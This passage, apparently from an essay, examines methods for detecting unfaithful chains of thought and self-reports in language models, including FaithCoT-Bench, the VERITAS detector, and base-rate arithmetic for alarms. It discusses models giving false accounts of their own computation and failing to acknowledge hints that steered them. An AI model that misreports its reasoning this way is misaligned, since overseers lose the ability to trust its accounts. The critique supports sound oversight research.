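Any score for correct reports therefore needs a *guess rate*, the share of correct reports from a model that hasn't learned the procedure. If *a* is the share of correct reports after training and *g* is the guess rate, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved is

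$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 43 percent of a model's reports were correct before training and 45 percent were correct after. A score of 45 percent may seem respectable, but the model gained only 2 of a possible 57 percentage points, or about 4 percent of the possible improvement. An unchanged rate doesn't prove that the model is still guessing, but it provides no evidence that the model has stopped.

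For addition, the guess rate for carrying is probably close to 100 percent, because nearly every explanation of addition in a model's training data describes it. A collection of test cases in which every model carries would therefore make almost any model look good at describing itself. If no model in the collection carried, a detector that rejected every report of carrying would score perfectly. The fairest collection would include both models that carry and models that don't, giving the same answers to the same questions. Ryd's two lookups suggest a way to build something similar, which is to train one copy of a model to add and another to subtract, then ask both the same question about which rule they used. Correct reports are evidence of self-knowledge only if the two copies' answers differ in the direction that matches their training.

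### Narrow training and small models

Ryd trained the models on very specific versions of the tasks, and they often did worse when a task changed slightly. A model that could sort a list, for example, had more trouble inserting a new number into a sorted list. Such narrow knowledge may be harder to put into words than a skill learned from varied examples. Haiku learned to add from a much wider range of text, so these results don't show how well it could describe the way it adds.

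Long training also damaged the models' ability to explain anything. Chess needed the most training, and the models tended to answer every question about chess with a move. Ryd mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to limit the damage, and without them the models could no longer give coherent explanations at all. A bad explanation of a chess move may therefore reflect a general loss of language ability rather than a specific inability to report the reasons for the move. A useful control would be to ask the models to explain a move that someone else had made.

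One reader of the study also objected that it covered only two fairly small models, and suspected that models trained to reason would do better. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b was trained to reason, and the reader conceded the point. Another reader expected different results from larger, more recent models and from tasks on which the models hadn't been directly trained. Both expectations are reasonable but need testing.

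### Labels based on the text alone

Researchers who want many examples of ordinary reasoning usually rely on human judgement. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, looking for eight signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipping an essential step, reversing a conclusion without explanation, or defending one option while neglecting the others.

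The annotators saw the question, the chain and the answer, but nothing from inside the model. All eight signs are flaws in the text, so annotators had no grounds for marking a flawless textbook account as false. If Haiku had written its account of carrying before answering 95, they would almost certainly have labelled it faithful. An honest account, such as "The sum is somewhere in the nineties and ends in 5, so it is 95", might do worse because it might well look as if it skipped steps.

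The two experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 to 0.97. But this was their agreement after they had discussed disputed cases, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Even perfect agreement would show only that they read the text the same way.

The labels may also partly reflect the quality of the reasoning. The instructions say that a chain with mistakes can still be faithful, and the annotators did label many such chains as faithful:

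| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Still, chains with wrong answers were more than twice as likely to be labeled unfaithful. The labels can't show whether models are actually less faithful on problems that are too hard for them, or whether annotators find flaws more easily in reasoning that goes wrong.

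This makes detectors' scores hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A rule that flagged every wrong answer would score about 52 on the totals above. Most of the methods that edit the written steps scored below that on most combinations of model and dataset. Language models that judged the text produced most of the best results, with scores as high as 79.

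These judges may have done best because they applied the same standard as the annotators: the benchmark's prompt for a judging model describes much the same flaws that the annotators looked for. Editing a step instead tests whether the answer depends on that step. When such a test disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. In the extreme case, a perfect detector would flag every polished but false account, and the benchmark would count each one as a false alarm.

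Shen and colleagues present the signs as practical substitutes for a reasoning process that nobody can observe, and they leave checking the signs against the models' internals to future work. Until someone does that, a high score on the benchmark is better evidence that a detector recognises suspicious writing than that it recognises false reports.

### A detector trained on these labels

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a detector called VERITAS that uses activations as well as text. It works in four steps:

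1. A model reads a question and a finished chain of thought, and the detector records its activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the activations at each layer into words that they make the model more likely to write.
3. The detector compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question to find the words that best separate them, such as "text", "provided" and "assess".
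4. A simple classifier uses the strength of these words, and how it changes across the layers and over the chain, to predict the label.

The chains came from FaithCoT-Bench and from BonaFide, a collection in which a misleading hint has led a model to a wrong answer. BonaFide counts a chain as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 50 percent:

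| Source of the chains | Chains | Labelled unfaithful | Score with Qwen3-4B | Score with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | 87.5% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Algebra | 354 | 22.9% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Logic | 400 | 31.8% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Misconceptions | 389 | 28.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Biomedicine | 161 | 40.4% | 64.1% | 62.1% |

VERITAS averaged 74.9 percent with Qwen and 73.7 percent with Llama, while the best alternative for each model averaged 65.5 and 64.4 percent. After training on one part of FaithCoT-Bench, the detector kept 88 to 90 percent of its usual performance on the other parts.

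But the activations usually came from a model that hadn't written the chain. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B read chains by several other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internals are private. Activations from Qwen and Llama can show how those models process the text, but not what happened inside Gemini when it produced the answer. Wang, He and colleagues describe the method as tracing the model's internal reasoning, but chains written by a different model can't support that description.

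Suppose two models write the same account of carrying before answering an addition problem with 95, but only one of them carries. A separate model that reads their text will have the same activations in both cases, so a detector that uses those activations must give the same result for both. At least one result will be wrong, however much training data the researchers use.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote some of the chains in FaithCoT-Bench. When a model rereads its own text after the same prompt, its activations should be much the same as when it wrote the text. A separate score for these chains would therefore be more informative, although their labels would still come from the text.

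The BonaFide labels are somewhat better founded, because the researchers planted the hint and kept only chains whose answer followed it. But a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, even if it misdescribes every other step. The high scores on BonaFide are evidence that VERITAS can detect an unacknowledged hint. That is useful for oversight, but the scores don't show that VERITAS could detect a false claim to have carried a digit.

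### What an alarm means

Even reliable error rates don't directly give the probability that a flagged report is false. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all reports that are false. If a detector flags a share *s* of false reports and a share *f* of true ones, and the base rate is *p*, then

$$P(\text{false report}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

The following figures are invented. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of false reports and 10 percent of true ones, and a tester applies it to 1,000 reports:

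| False reports among the 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 875 | 700 | 12 or 13 | 98% |

The detector is the same in each row. In the first row, most alarms are wrong because there are so many true reports to flag by mistake. Alarms are rarely wrong in the last row, which has the same share of unfaithful chains as BonaFide. A tester who expected alarms to be as reliable where only 5 percent of reports were false would be badly misled.

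An unflagged report is also more likely to be false in the second row, where 100 of 550 are false (18 percent), than in the first, where 10 of 865 are (about 1 percent).

If 5 percent of reports are false, this detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to just under 0.5 percent for 90 percent of its alarms to be right. Showing a rate that low would take about 640 independent reports known to be true, with no false alarms. BonaFide has 127 chains labelled faithful. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

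Nobody knows the base rate of false reports about how a model adds. It would depend on the model, the sums and how the tester asked the question. Haiku's report of carrying was false for 36 + 59, but one traced example isn't enough to estimate the rate for other models and kinds of sum.
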